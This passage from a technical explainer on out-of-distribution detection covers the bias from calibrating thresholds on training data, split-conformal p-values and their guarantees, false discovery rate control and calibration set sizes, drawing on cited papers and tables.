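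These figures reflect only the error in estimating the mean and covariance, because no network was trained on the points before the Gaussian was fitted. A real detector's network has usually trained on the same images, and memorising them can add to the bias. Real features also aren't exactly Gaussian, so the table shows how the bias grows with $d$ and shrinks with $n$ but doesn't predict the rate for a particular network.

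Industrial statisticians have long treated the data used to fit a model differently from new data. *Statistical Details for Individual Observations*, from the documentation for the statistics package JMP, distinguishes two kinds of process-monitoring control chart. Phase I charts plot the same data used to set their limits, and they take their upper limit from the beta distribution. Phase II charts instead use statistics from a historical data set.

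Estimation error may also make the detector worse at ranking inputs, and changing the threshold can't fix that. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and LSUN scenes as OOD data, the Mahalanobis detector caught 98.1% of the scenes at a 5% false alarm rate. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, it caught only 56.6%. Haroush and colleagues suspect that the detector had too few samples to estimate its large covariance matrices well.

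### Measured false alarm rates

*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) is one of the few papers that report how often a threshold derived from training data raises false alarms on new images. It uses MVTec AD, a collection of industrial inspection photographs in 15 categories, where the task is to spot defective items. The method extracts features from normal training images with EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and fits a Gaussian to those features.

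Their threshold comes from the chi-square distribution, not from a percentile of the training scores. The squared distance would follow that distribution if the features were Gaussian and the estimated mean and covariance were exactly right, so this threshold also ignores estimation error. In the example above with 500 points, it would be about 155 and would give a false alarm rate of about 75%.

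Rippel and colleagues compared the intended false alarm rate with the rate on the test images:

| Intended false alarm rate | EfficientNet-B0: false alarm rate | EfficientNet-B0: detection rate | EfficientNet-B4: false alarm rate | EfficientNet-B4: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 30.4% | 89.1% | 66.1% | 98.4% |
| 4.6% | 19.3% | 84.2% | 56.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.3% | 13.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% | 95.9% |

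B4 is the larger network and has the higher AUROC, 97.1% compared with 93.2%. But it flagged more than half of the normal test images, when it was meant to flag only 4.6% of them. A reader who saw only the AUROC and the detection rate would think B4 was the better detector in practice.

Rippel and colleagues had already reduced the problem in these results by adding altered copies of the images to each training set before estimating the covariance. Without the copies, B0 flagged 99.8% of normal images at an intended rate of 0.3%. Removing the feature directions with the least variance lowered B0's false alarm rate at the 4.6% target from 19.3% to 10.1%, but it also lowered the AUROC to 90.3%.

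Some of this is expected from the Gaussian example, since small training sets and many features both increase estimation error, but estimation error probably isn't the only cause. For B0, the false alarm rate was about right at a target of 31.7% and 45 times too high at 0.3%. This suggests that the features produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian does, which would make a chi-square threshold inaccurate even with unlimited training data. The network's memorisation of the training images can't be a cause, because EfficientNet had trained on ImageNet rather than on the inspection photographs.

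### Reused validation data in a text classifier

Validation samples can cause the same problem if a detector has already used them for something else. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, studied classifiers that sort messages to a chatbot by what the customer wants. They treated known kinds of request as ID and all others as OOD. They trained the classifiers from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on seven datasets and averaged results over ten runs.

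One method chose the threshold using all the ID validation messages, which had already been used to tune the classifier. The other set aside a random third of those messages to choose the threshold and tuned the classifier on the rest. Both methods also used OOD validation messages and picked the threshold with the highest sum of ID accuracy and detection rate.

Results on the test messages of three datasets show how much this changed. Accuracy here counts a known request as correct if the system assigns the right class, and an unknown one as correct if the system flags it:

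| Dataset | Score | AUROC, reused data | AUROC, held-out data | Accuracy, reused data | Accuracy, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | maximum softmax probability | 96.5% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| CLINC | Mahalanobis | 97.6% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 92.1% |
| CLINC | cosine similarity | 97.4% | 97.4% | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| BANK77OOS | maximum softmax probability | 90.6% | 89.8% | 79.7% | 79.5% |
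| BANK77OOS | Mahalanobis | 94.2% | 94.1% | 71.6% | 83.4% |
| BANK77OOS | cosine similarity | 93.5% | 93.6% | 52.5% | 83.1% |
| OOSBANK | maximum softmax probability | 93.5% | 93.8% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| OOSBANK | Mahalanobis | 96.6% | 96.6% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| OOSBANK | cosine similarity | 96.0% | 96.2% | 77.7% | 90.7% |

The cosine score is a nearest-neighbour method. It finds the validation message whose features point in the direction closest to the new message's, and gives a low OOD score if the match is close. When the same validation messages were also used for calibration, each ID message apparently matched itself, which would explain why the validation AUROC was 100.0% on all seven datasets. A threshold that separates exact matches from OOD messages will also reject many new ID messages, because they have no exact match.

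The cosine detector, when calibrated on its own training samples, was right on 52.5% of the BANK77OOS test messages. This is barely better than flagging every message as OOD, which would be right 51.0% of the time because 2,080 of the 4,080 messages are OOD. On OOSBANK, the Mahalanobis detector was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.0% for flagging everything.

Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation messages during tuning, but their softmax results make this unlikely to be the main cause. The softmax score came from the same kind of classifier, tuned on the same messages, and its accuracy hardly depended on how they chose the threshold.

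A more direct explanation is that the distance scores used the validation messages as reference points. The cosine score certainly did, but the paper does not specify which messages were used to compute the means and covariance for the Mahalanobis score. If they were the validation messages, the Mahalanobis detector had the same problem as the Gaussian example. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was at least 99.3% on the reused validation data of every dataset, but as low as 90.6% on test data.

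Holding out a third of the ID validation messages left fewer for tuning, but it changed the test AUROC of the two distance scores by at most 0.4 percentage points on any of the seven datasets. The experiment provides less evidence about thresholds taken from the messages used to *train* the classifier. The softmax score might do worse with those thresholds, since training affects the weights much more than tuning does.

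### Two calibration experiments with the same detection rates

Haroush and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between calibrating image detectors on training data and calibrating them on held-out data. Their two experiments used MaSF, the version of their detector that starts from the largest activation in each channel.

In one run of Lee and colleagues' benchmark, only training images served as the reference for the p-values, and the false alarm guarantee no longer held.

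They plotted the p-values of ID test images against a uniform distribution. If the p-values are uniform, 5% of ID images get a p-value of 0.05 or less, 10% get 0.10 or less, and so on. More small p-values than that would mean too many false alarms.

Most of the plots looked uniform or conservative, with too few small p-values. The exception was ResNet-34, whose p-values away from the tails were too small, which is also the effect training-sample bias would have. But a 5% false alarm rate depends on the lower tail, so this does not show that ResNet-34 would have exceeded 5%.

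The good plots are not strong evidence that calibrating on training images is safe either. To produce them, Haroush and colleagues computed a p-value for every class and kept the largest. The p-value for an image's true class is enough to control false alarms, and the largest is at least as high, so using it can only reduce them. That reduction may have offset a bias from the training images.

The second experiment followed the valid procedure for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It left out CIFAR-100, which had too few images to split. It calibrated the final score on 800 images per class that the network had not trained on, and checked the p-values on another 200 such images per class. The earlier steps still used training images. This time the p-values followed the uniform distribution.

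With ten classes, the check used 2,000 images per dataset. If the actual false alarm rate were 5%, the rate measured on 2,000 images would typically be within about half a percentage point of it, so the check could reveal a large error. However, Haroush and colleagues show only the plots and do not report the rates.

Both experiments included the same 12 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset. On these, at a 5% false alarm rate, MaSF detected an average of 98.1% of OOD images with either training or held-out calibration. The largest difference was for a DenseNet trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where the detection rate was 86.8% with training calibration and 87.1% with held-out calibration.

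This comparison cannot reveal excess false alarms, because both thresholds came from the ID test images. Suppose calibration on training images halved every p-value. An engineer who flagged images with p-values up to 0.05 would then get 10% false alarms. But the benchmark uses whichever threshold gives 5% false alarms on the ID test images, which would now be 0.025. The detector would flag the same images as before, so its detection rate would not change.

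What the matching averages do show is that the valid procedure has no real cost in detection.

### When the reference samples change the ranking

Halving every p-value keeps the images in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. But in some detectors, changing the reference samples can reorder the images and so change the AUROC. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested two such detectors in *The Signal in the Noise*. They trained a normalising flow, a network that estimates how probable an image is, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 5,000 for validation.

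The first detector, Typicality, flags an image if its probability $p(x)$ is unusually high or unusually low:

$$S(x) = \left|-\log p(x) - \hat H\right|$$

Here $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the reference images. The second, DoSE, computes three statistics for each image, including its log-probability. It estimates how common each value is among the reference images and gives a high score to images with rare values. Both methods originally used the training images as the reference, so Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test with validation images:

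| Detector | OOD dataset | AUROC, training images as reference | AUROC, validation images as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | SVHN | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Typicality | CelebA | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| DoSE | SVHN | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| DoSE | CelebA | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Validation images gave slightly better results on SVHN and slightly worse ones on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA results mean little, because both detectors did worse than random guessing there.

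The formula may explain why Typicality improved on SVHN. The network gave SVHN images higher probabilities than new CIFAR-10 images, so their $-\log p$ was lower. If the network had also overfitted its training images, their average $-\log p$ would be too low, putting $\hat H$ too close to the SVHN images. Calculating $\hat H$ from validation images instead would move it away from SVHN and towards the new CIFAR-10 images.

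Even so, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points. Bomatter and colleagues found still smaller differences for their detector, SITN, which had an AUROC of 94.6% on SVHN with validation images and 94.8% with training images. This evidence comes from one network trained on CIFAR-10, but any effect on the AUROC was small compared with the gap between detectors.

They also compared intended and actual false alarm rates for SITN, though only with held-out data. SITN computes two statistics, converts each to a percentile among the reference images, and takes the larger percentile as its score. Even without training bias, a threshold of 95 on this score doesn't give the intended 5% false alarm rate. Each statistic exceeds its 95th percentile for 5% of ID images, so if the two are independent, at least one does so for 9.75%.

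Bomatter and colleagues solved this by dividing the held-out images in two. They used one part to get the percentiles for the two statistics and the other to calibrate the combined score. The actual false alarm rates then closely followed the intended ones. As in the held-out experiment of Haroush and colleagues, they fixed everything that goes into the score before using separate samples for the final step.

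### Which reported numbers change?

The false alarm rate at the chosen threshold changes most. It can be several times the intended rate if the detector stores its calibration samples or estimates many parameters from them. The detection rate at that threshold also rises, which makes the detector look better than it is. For example, EfficientNet-B4 has a detection rate of 97.3%, but its false alarm rate is 56.0%.

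Accuracy and the F-measure also depend on the threshold, but setting it too low doesn't always make them worse. In the example with twenty scores, lowering the threshold from 12 to 7 reduces accuracy from 80% to 75%. If the test set had ten times as many OOD images with the same mix of scores, the same change would raise accuracy from 72% to 87%. A test set made up mostly of OOD samples can therefore hide a threshold that is far too low.

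AUROC and FPR95 mostly stay the same, because neither uses a threshold from the training set. They can change if the training samples affect the score itself, but in the experiments with Typicality, DoSE and MaSF the differences were at most 1.3 percentage points. Calibrating on training data is therefore unlikely to have much effect on a published ranking of detectors by these two metrics.

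## Why does conformal prediction keep calibration data separate, and what does it guarantee?

The bias from calibrating on training samples depends on the network, the number of features and the size of the training set, so an engineer can rarely calculate and correct it. Conformal prediction avoids this bias by ranking each new score among the scores of ID samples that were not used to build the detector. This limits the false alarm rate for any network and any scoring function.

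Conformal prediction is best known for turning a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In OOD detection, it gives each input a p-value instead.

### From scores to p-values

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the standard version, called split-conformal because it splits the ID data in two:

1. Fit the model and its OOD score on the training set, then leave both unchanged.
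2. Compute the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of the $n$ samples in the calibration set.
3. Compute the new input's score, $S_{\text{new}}$, and turn its rank among the calibration scores into a p-value with the formula below.
4. Flag the input as OOD if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the engineer will tolerate.

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge S_{\text{new}}}{n+1}$$

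With 999 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags an image if at most 49 calibration scores equal or exceed its own, because (1 + 49)/1,000 = 0.05. This is the same as flagging any image that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score. An image that scores higher than all 999 gets the smallest possible p-value, 0.001.

The 1 added to the count stands for the new input, and it matters most when the calibration set is small. The engineer with ten ID scores, who would tolerate one false alarm per ten images, put the threshold at 12 because only one of the ten scores was higher. But a new ID image has a 2 in 11 chance of scoring above the second-highest of ten calibration scores, so this method gives 18% false alarms on average. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest score, 15, for an average false alarm rate of 1 in 11, or 9%. The higher threshold lowers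 the detection rate on the ten OOD images from 70% to 50%.

### Why the guarantee holds

If the 999 calibration images and one new ID image are exchangeable, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 1,000th. The detector flags the new image only if its score is among the 50 highest, so the probability of flagging it is 50/1,000, or 5%.

For any $n$ and $\alpha$, the same argument gives

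$$P(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\lfloor\,\rfloor$ means rounding down. The equality assumes that no two scores are the same. Ties can only raise a p-value, so they make false alarms rarer.

The argument does not require Gaussian features or accurate estimates from the detector. In the earlier example with 128 features and 500 training points, the covariance estimate was poor enough to cause 81% false alarms. With a threshold set from held-out points, the same estimate would give the intended 5%, because it would inflate the calibration scores as much as the new ones.

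If the score was also trained on the calibration images, the ranks are no longer equally likely. For example, if the k = 1 nearest-neighbour detector from the previous section stores its 999 calibration images, a new image ranks first nearly every time and gets a p-value of 0.001. The 1,000 images may well be exchangeable, but their scores are not, because the detector stored every image except the new one.

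### Which steps can still use training data?

Only the final ranking needs held-out samples. Anything the engineer fixes before scoring them can come from the training set, including the network's weights, the class means and the stored neighbours. An engineer can therefore calibrate a finished detector without retraining it, given some ID samples that the detector has never used. The software package nonconform, by Hennhöfer and colleagues, includes this option.

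The detector built by Haroush and colleagues shows how far this can go. Its channel and layer steps use only training images, as described earlier, and produce one p-value per layer, $q_1, \dots, q_L$. The last step combines these with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$T = -2\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log q_l$$

A large $T$ means that many layers responded unusually. The layers' p-values are biased because they come from comparisons with training images, and correlated because neighbouring layers respond to similar things. The textbook distribution of $T$ therefore does not apply, since it assumes valid and independent p-values.

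Neither fault affects the false alarm guarantee, because Haroush and colleagues compare $T$ with its values on held-out images, and those values have the same bias and correlations. Using separate held-out images for the earlier steps as well would be valid, but they consider it a waste of data.

Bomatter and colleagues split the held-out images for their detector, SITN, into two parts. One part supplies the percentiles used to combine SITN's two statistics into a score, and the other calibrates that score. They keep the parts separate because images used for both would have helped to define the score, whereas a new image would not.

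They prove a limit on the false alarm rate that allows for errors in both parts. With 5,000 held-out images split equally, an intended rate of 5%, and 90% confidence, their formula gives a limit of about 18%, which is much looser than necessary. Once the percentiles are fixed, the combined score is an ordinary score function, even if the percentiles are inaccurate. The ranking argument then applies to the other 2,500 images and gives an average false alarm rate of at most 5%. Inaccurate percentiles could make the detector miss more OOD images, but they would not cause extra false alarms.

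A calibration set can also influence the network during training. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise artificial outliers, which are created by moving away from a class mean in directions where the training features hardly vary. To decide how far to move, the method scores calibration images at the start of each training epoch. It places the outliers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those scores, so that they are neither too easy nor too hard to tell from ID data.

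The network never learns to classify these calibration images, but they affect its weights by determining where the outliers go. Karzanov and Detyniecki accept that this breaks exchangeability. They keep a second calibration set out of training altogether and use it to compute p-values after the weights are final.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not cover the detection rate. A detector that scored inputs at random would flag 5% of ID inputs, as intended, but only 5% of OOD inputs. Bomatter and colleagues point out that limiting the share of missed OOD inputs requires assumptions about what the OOD data look like, which ID calibration samples cannot supply.

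Karzanov and Detyniecki report some extreme results for classifiers trained on ten dog breeds, with five other breeds as OOD data. With a common score computed from the logits, the AUROC was 99.6%. When they switched to conformal p-values, two versions of their method had an AUROC of 50.0%, no better than guessing, and a third had 2.4%.

They suspect that the calibration set was too small. They computed a separate p-value for each breed, and the dataset had only 1,394 training images, so each breed had few images for calibration and the p-values were coarse. Coarse p-values could explain an AUROC of 50%, since many images would get the same p-value, but not one of 2.4%, which means that OOD dogs almost always looked more typical than ID dogs. More calibration images would not fix a score that ranks inputs the wrong way round. Two of the three versions also did worse than guessing on retinal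 photographs, although that dataset had 28,086 training images. Valid calibration would still limit false alarms in all these cases.

The guarantee also applies to ID inputs as a whole, not to each class separately. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the false alarm rate is 1% for nine of them and 41% for the tenth. The overall rate is 5%, as intended, but the detector is close to useless for the tenth class. The same could happen with photographs taken at night or by a particular camera.

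Separate calibration for each class can prevent this. Haroush and colleagues compute a p-value for each class and keep the largest. If each p-value comes from held-out images of its class, this rule limits the false alarm rate to $\alpha$ within every class. However, each class then needs enough calibration images of its own. With only ten per class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, so a detector with $\alpha = 0.05$ would never flag anything.

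Checking only the class that the classifier predicts weakens the guarantee. If the prediction is wrong, the detector compares the image with the wrong class and may well flag it. The false alarm rate can be as high as roughly $\alpha$ plus the classifier's error rate, or about 10% when both are 5%. Most of the extra flags would be on misclassified images, which some users would want to know about anyway.

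The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, a property called marginal validity. An engineer has only one calibration set, and with an unlucky one the rate might stay at 6% for as long as the detector is in use. How far the rate can be from 5% depends on the size of the calibration set (see the next section). The guarantee also no longer holds if new ID inputs stop resembling the calibration samples.

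### Testing many inputs at once

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an engineer screens 10,000 inputs, 100 of which are OOD. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector flags about 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Even if it catches all 100 OOD inputs, 83% of its flags are wrong. This share is the false discovery proportion, and its average over repeated experiments is the false discovery rate.

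The usual way to limit the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th one with $k\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is now the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then finds the largest $k$ for which the p-value is within its limit, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Here is an invented example with ten inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$:

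| Rank $k$ | p-value | Limit $k\alpha/m$ | Within its limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 to 10 | all above 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.10 | no | no |

The procedure flags the third input, even though its p-value is above its limit, because the fourth input's p-value is within its own limit. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 would also have flagged the fifth input.

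Some methods for combining p-values don't work with conformal p-values, because p-values from a shared calibration set are not independent. If the calibration images happen to have unusually low scores, every new image looks more anomalous than it should. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* calculates the correlation between the p-values of any two ID inputs as $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs. That is only about 0.001 for 999 calibration images, but it applies to every one of the many pairs in a large batch.

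Fisher's formula shows the consequences. This time it combines the p-values of $m$ different inputs, to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs at all. If all of them are ID and $v$ is the variance of a single term in the sum, the variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = m v \left(1 + \frac{m-1}{n+2}\right)$$

The standard test assumes that the variance is $mv$. For a batch of ten inputs and 999 calibration images, the true variance differs from this by under 1%. But with three test inputs for every calibration image, the true variance is about four times as large, so the standard deviation is twice as large. A cut-off meant to be 1.64 standard deviations above the average is then only 0.82 true standard deviations above it, so the test wrongly raises an alarm for 20.5% of large batches without OOD inputs, instead of the intended 5%. As the number of test inputs per calibration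 image grows, the false-alarm rate approaches 50%.

When all inputs are ID, $T$ averages about $2m$. For large batches, dividing the difference between $T$ and $2m$ by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$ before making the comparison brings the error rate back to 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs no correction for the shared calibration set. Sharing the set makes the p-values positively dependent, but statisticians had already proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a certain kind of positive dependence. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that conformal p-values have this kind of dependence. The false discovery rate is then at most $\alpha$ times the share of test inputs that are ID.

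The paper also tests the procedure on seven datasets, including credit card transactions and measurements from mammograms. It uses an isolation forest, a detector that scores an input by how easily random splits separate it from the rest of the data. One in ten test inputs was an outlier, and the target for the false discovery rate was 20%. The experiments used a refinement, Storey's correction, which estimates the share of ID inputs and relaxes the limits to match:

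| Dataset | Average false discovery rate | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5% | 0% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 67.9% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 75.4% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% |

The false discovery rate stayed at or below the target except on Digits, where it was slightly higher. A difference that small could easily come from the limited number of random splits. The detection rate ranged from near 0% to near 100%, depending on how well the isolation forest suited the data. Hennhöfer and colleagues got similar results on Shuttle with the same kind of detector and 1,000 calibration samples. In one run with a 20% target, 18% of the flags were false and the detector caught 99% of the outliers.

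These rates are also averages over splits. On the mammography data, the average was 18.7%, but the rate was at least 28.6% in a tenth of the splits.

### Choosing the threshold later and using side information

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee assumes that the engineer chooses $\alpha$ in advance. It no longer holds if the engineer tries 5%, finds very few outliers and then switches to 10%. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the false discovery proportion in the actual batch rather than its average. Their bounds hold for all p-value cut-offs at once, so the engineer can choose a cut-off after seeing the results.

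The ranking argument also implies that, if all the inputs are ID, the joint distribution of their p-values depends only on the numbers of calibration samples and test inputs. Song and colleagues can therefore simulate this distribution with random numbers, without using the data or the detector. From these simulations, they draw a curve that has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of staying above the share of ID p-values below the cut-off, for all cut-offs at once.

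Suppose the curve shows that at most 3.5% of ID inputs have p-values of 0.02 or less. A batch of 1,000 inputs would then produce at most 35 false alarms at that cut-off. If the detector flags 100 of them, at most 35% of the flags are false. The 90% confidence still applies if the engineer looks at the limits for many cut-offs before choosing one.

Another method uses side information, such as the time or place at which an input arrived. If network attacks usually come at certain hours, inputs from those hours deserve more suspicion. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, divide each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers are more likely. The results are no longer valid p-values, so they need a second calibration.

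For this they use a "mirror" set, which contains one extra ID sample for each test input. Each mirror sample gets the same weight as its partner. If the test input is also ID, either of the two is equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value. The number of pairs in which the mirror sample's p-value is very small and lower than its partner's therefore indicates how many ID test inputs have a very small p-value, lower than their mirror sample's, by chance.

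For example, if test inputs win 60 pairs below some cut-off and mirror samples win five, the estimated false discovery proportion is (1 + 5)/60, or 10%. The weights can depend on the test data, as long as swapping a test input with its mirror sample doesn't change them. The drawback is that the method needs a lot of ID data, because screening 10,000 inputs requires 10,000 mirror samples in addition to the training set and the ordinary calibration set.

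## How many calibration samples are needed?

The number of calibration samples needed depends mainly on the target false alarm rate. With about 1,000 ID samples, the actual rate will usually be within roughly one percentage point of a 5% target, but a 0.01% target can require hundreds of thousands of samples.

### How far one calibration set can miss

Once an engineer fixes the threshold, the detector's actual false alarm rate is also fixed, and it may be above or below the target. The distribution of that rate follows from the ranking argument.

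The conformal rule puts the threshold at the $\ell$-th highest calibration score, where $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. For each calibration sample, consider the share of all possible ID inputs that score higher than it does. If no scores tie, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The $n$ calibration samples therefore amount to $n$ uniform random numbers, and the actual false alarm rate $F$ is the $\ell$-th smallest of them. That number follows a Beta distribution:

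$$F \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \text{mean } \frac{\ell}{n+1}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\ell\,(n+1-\ell)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}$$

Neither the network nor the score function appears in the formula, so an engineer can work out the risk before collecting any data. For a 5% target:

| Calibration samples | Average false alarm rate | Standard deviation | Range for 90% of calibration sets |
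|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 2.2 points | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 5% | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With 99 or 999 samples, the average rate is exactly 5%, and round numbers such as 100 or 1,000 give almost the same results. With 99 samples, one engineer in twenty would get a rate above 9%. With 999, the chance of exceeding 6% is about 8%.

The false-alarm rate varies more, relative to its target, when the target is lower. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of the target, is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n\alpha$ is about the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold. With 999 samples, a 5% target leaves about 50 scores at or above the threshold, which gives a relative standard deviation of 14%. A 1% target leaves about ten, which raises it to 32%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* warns that a 1% target can still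 produce more than 1.5% false alarms with 1,600 calibration samples. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of this is about 3%.

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on real images. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, includes more than 530,000 extra images, which they divided into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, then measured the actual rate on the roughly 520,000 images outside that set. The theory predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points in these rates. They fitted a Beta distribution to the 53 measured rates, and its parameters were very close to the predicted ones.

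### The smallest possible p-value

With $n$ calibration samples, a conformal p-value cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$, because the formula also counts the new input. A detector whose target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is below this minimum never flags anything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 calibration samples, a 1% target 99, and a 0.01% target 9,999. *A level is not a rank* (2026), an audit of ten conformal-prediction libraries, calls $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$ the "feasibility floor" and notes that no deterministic rule can deliver the requested rate with fewer samples.

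Software can hide this problem. In the first example, the two highest of the ten ID scores were 12 and 15. A common percentile function computes the 95th percentile of all ten by interpolating between those two, which gives 13.65. A threshold of 15 would already give 9% false alarms on average, so 13.65 must give more. The audit describes a call as "silent" if it returns a number below the floor without an error or a warning.

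The floor causes more trouble when an engineer screens many inputs with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Deng and Fu (2026) show in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the procedure must flag either at least $m/(\alpha(n+1))$ of the $m$ inputs or none. With 1,000 inputs, a 10% target and 99 calibration samples, it flags at least 100 inputs or none. With 9,999 calibration samples, it can flag a single input.

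Deng and Fu study a way round the floor that adds a random number to the rank. If $A$ calibration scores are higher than the new score, and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the smoothed p-value is

$$p = \frac{A + U}{n+1}$$

The ordinary p-value always uses $U = 1$. Smoothing makes the average false alarm rate exactly $\alpha$. With 50 calibration samples and a 5% target, the ordinary rule's average rate is only 2/51, or 3.9%.

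They tested this on simulated scores, drawing ID scores from a standard normal distribution and OOD scores from the same distribution shifted up by 1.5. With one calibration set of 50 samples, smoothing raised the detection rate from 37.1% to 41.9%, close to the 44.1% achievable if the ID distribution were known exactly. It also raised the false alarm rate from 3.5% to 4.6%. With one calibration set of 500, smoothing made little difference, and the false alarm rate was high by chance, at 5.7% with or without smoothing.

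Smoothing can't correct an unlucky calibration set, as the variance of the smoothed p-value shows. For an input that a share $q$ of all ID inputs would outscore, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{n\,q(1-q) + 1/12}{(n+1)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the choice of calibration samples, and the 1/12 comes from the random number. With $n = 50$ and $q = 0.05$, the two terms are 2.4 and 0.08, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of calibration samples.

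The method also has practical drawbacks. A detector may flag an input on one run and accept it on the next, and each input needs its own independent random number. Giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores breaks the guarantee. In simulations with 19 calibration samples and a 5% target, Deng and Fu measured false discovery rates of 31% and 36%.

### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

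An engineer who cannot risk a threshold that happens to give too many false alarms can add a safety margin by choosing a higher one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) use the Beta distribution to calculate this margin in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They study prediction intervals for engineering models, where a true value outside its interval counts as the equivalent of a false alarm. Without the margin, with 100 calibration samples and a 10% target, about 46% of calibration sets give an error rate above 10%, and about 10% give one above 14%.

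In terms of OOD detection, their method puts the threshold at the $\ell$-th highest calibration score for the largest $\ell$ that satisfies

$$P\big(\mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\, n+1-\ell) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The actual false alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For a 5% target and 90% confidence, the threshold moves from the 50th-highest score to the 41st-highest with 999 samples, which lowers the average false alarm rate to 4.1%. With 99 samples, it moves from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest, and the average falls to 2.0%. A small calibration set can still reliably limit the false alarm rate, but the detector will miss more OOD inputs.

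This method covers one target chosen in advance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* defines a stronger property, calibration-conditional validity, which covers every cut-off at once:

$$P\Big[\,P\big(p_{\text{cc}} \le t \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \le t \;\text{ for all } t\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over a new ID input, and the outer one is over the choice of calibration set. With $\delta = 0.1$, at least 90% of calibration sets would give p-values that stay valid as long as new ID inputs keep the same distribution.

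To achieve this, the paper replaces each ordinary p-value $i/(n+1)$ with a larger number $b_i$. One choice, the Simes correction, uses

$$b_i = 1 - \delta^{1/k} \left( \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{n+1-i-j}{n-j} \right)^{1/k}, \qquad k = \frac{n}{2}$$

and sets $b_i = 1$ for p-values above about one half. For $i = 1$ the product equals 1, which leaves $b_1 = 1-\delta^{2/n}$. With 1,000 calibration samples and 90% confidence, the smallest p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 rises to 0.0377. A textbook confidence band that adds the same amount everywhere would raise the smallest one to about 0.04. Keeping the smallest p-values small matters because they decide which inputs the detector flags.

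Covering all cut-offs requires a more conservative threshold than covering one. With 1,000 samples and a 5% cut-off, the Simes correction moves the threshold to the 33rd-highest score, compared with the 41st for a single cut-off at the same confidence. More data never removes this conservatism entirely, because even with unlimited samples a 5% cut-off would give at most 3.75% false alarms.

The Monte Carlo correction fixes that weakness. It follows the Simes values for the smallest p-values and switches to a tighter curve for larger ones. This curve is accurate only for large calibration sets, so the software simulates many sets of uniform random numbers, without using real data, and adjusts the curve until the combined curve holds with the chosen confidence.

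The paper also applied this correction in its isolation-forest experiments, again with a 20% target for the false discovery rate. The table compares the rate exceeded in only a tenth of the splits, and the average detection rate:

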